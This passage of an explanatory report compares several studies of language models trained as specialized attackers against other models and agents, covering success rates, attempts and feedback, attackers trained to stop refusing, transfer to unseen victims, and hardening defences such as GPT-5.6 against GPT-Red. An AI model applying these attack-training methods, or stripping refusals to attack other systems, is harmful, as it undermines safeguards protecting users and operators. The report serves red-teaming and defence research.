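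However, the leading models sometimes refused to attack, and Lanyado and Cohen skipped the tools involved. If those tools still counted towards the total, the leading models' rates understate their skill. The test also left out newer generalists, such as Claude Fable 5, which was available by July. The test shows that a small specialist can match somewhat older leading models in practice, refusals included, but not that it attacks as well as the best generalists.

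The first trained version had reached only 59.6%. Lanyado and Cohen then removed refusals from the training data, added more styles of attack, and had a panel of other models comment on the attacker's plans. If the panel also took part in the final test, some of the last 6.5 points of improvement came from its comments rather than from training.

The four studies differ in nearly every condition that affects the results:

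| Study | Attacker's size | Victim | Access to victim | Attempts | Result before and after training | Unseen victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padmakumar and colleagues | 8 billion | Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12b | One message | One per prompt | 34% to 85% on familiar goals; 21% to 29% or 38% on new ones | Mixed |
| Nellessen and Kachman | 7 billion | Qwen2.5 32B agent | Conversation of up to three turns | 100 per task, counted separately | 1.7% to 67.0% | 0% to 58% on eleven others |
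| *GPT-Red* | Same as GPT-5.5 (unpublished) | GPT-5.1 agent | Can try out drafts | Repeated trials, then one final attack | Higher than GPT-5.5 with equal trials | Attacks work on other GPT-5 models |
| Lanyado and Cohen | 30 billion | 30 agents | Sees replies and adapts | Repeated | 52.4% to 66.1% | Trained on simulated agents |

### More attempts, feedback and removed refusals

An attacker may improve after training for reasons other than specialization. It may get more attempts, learn more from the victim's replies, or stop refusing to attack.

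Extra attempts can't explain most of the gain against Nellessen and Kachman's original victim. The untrained model succeeded on 15.0% of tasks with ten tries, while the trained model succeeded on 67.0% with one. At 1.7% per attempt, the untrained model would need at least 65 tries per task to catch up. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, though, the untrained model succeeded on 58.3% of tasks with ten tries, slightly more than the trained model did with one. A modest number of extra attempts can do as much as specialized training when the untrained model already has a reasonable chance of success.

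Feedback helps an attacker even without training. *GPT-Red* compares a frozen attacker that could revise its attack after each reply with the same attacker making an equal number of independent tries. Revising worked better, and its advantage grew with the number of tries. A fair comparison of two attackers therefore has to give both the same access, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

A trained attacker can succeed without feedback during the attack. Nellessen and Kachman trained one version that could send only a single message and another that could hold a short conversation. During training, the single-message version reached a best success rate of 73.1% and the conversational version reached 77.4%. The attacker had already learned from the victim's behaviour in training which attacks worked, as the cyclic attacker had.

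Fewer refusals are harder to rule out as an explanation for the gains. Padmakumar and colleagues deliberately started from a model with safety training. If that model sometimes refused to write an attack, each refusal counted as a failure, and attack training would have raised the success rate by teaching the model to cooperate. Fewer refusals could also explain part of GPT-Red's lead over GPT-5.5. Lanyado and Cohen trained their model not to refuse on purpose.

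A cleaner baseline would be a model that doesn't refuse but hasn't been trained to attack, like those used for the capability-gap curve. OpenAI's smaller experiment comes closest, because its attacker started as an internal model without refusal training. Early versions were poor attackers and later ones were much better, so training must have added some skill. For the two small Qwen attackers, nobody has separated gains in skill from greater willingness to attack.

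### How closely they resemble the Go attackers

The attacker that Nellessen and Kachman trained most resembles the Go attackers. It is smaller than its victim, it trained against a fixed victim, and it succeeded less often against all eleven other victims than against that one. Against three of the eleven, it did worse than the same model before training. These drops were only one to two points, because the untrained model rarely succeeded either, but a general improvement in attacking would not have caused any drop. Separate training runs all produced variants of one approach, which also suggests a narrow specialist.

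The trained language model transfers to new victims much better than the cyclic attacker, which rarely beat Go engines from other projects. More than half of the language model's attacks on DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash worked. One likely reason is that it was already a capable model when training began, whereas the Go attackers started from random weights. Even before training, a fair share of its attacks on those two victims succeeded.

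Nobody seems to have measured how much general ability any of these attackers lost, which is the largest gap in the evidence. The Go attacker lost to a novice, so it is a poor player overall. A language model that has learned to attack might still answer questions and write software as well as before. It would then be more like Pelrine, a good player who learned the Go attack from that program, than like the program itself.

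Other kinds of training suggest that the loss could be very small or very large. Removing refusals barely changed the MMLU-Pro scores of the attackers behind the capability-gap curve. But *TamperBench* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, the model that Padmakumar and colleagues started from, lost about 0.41 in MMLU-Pro accuracy after training on harmful examples that changed all its weights. That was an extreme case, chosen because it produced the most harmful answers, regardless of the damage to other abilities. NVIDIA's attacker probably lost much less, because training changed only 0.02% of its weights. OpenAI included ordinary training when it trained GPT-Red, to preserve the model's general abilities, but hasn't published scores that show whether this worked.

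Testing each attacker on the same benchmark before and after training would take little effort and would show whether the training made it a worse model overall. A large drop in the score alongside a large rise in attack success would be the language-model version of the Go result. Without that test, Nellessen and Kachman's attacker is good evidence that specialized training can enable a smaller model to beat a larger one, but not that the training made the smaller model worse overall.

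The defences against GPT-Red also resemble KataGo's. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, after which GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts in the competition scenarios. Across tests on strong attacks and types of task kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. GPT-Red could adapt to GPT-5.6 during an attack, but OpenAI does not report results for an attacker trained further against the finished model. In Go, attackers trained further in this way defeated the hardened engines.
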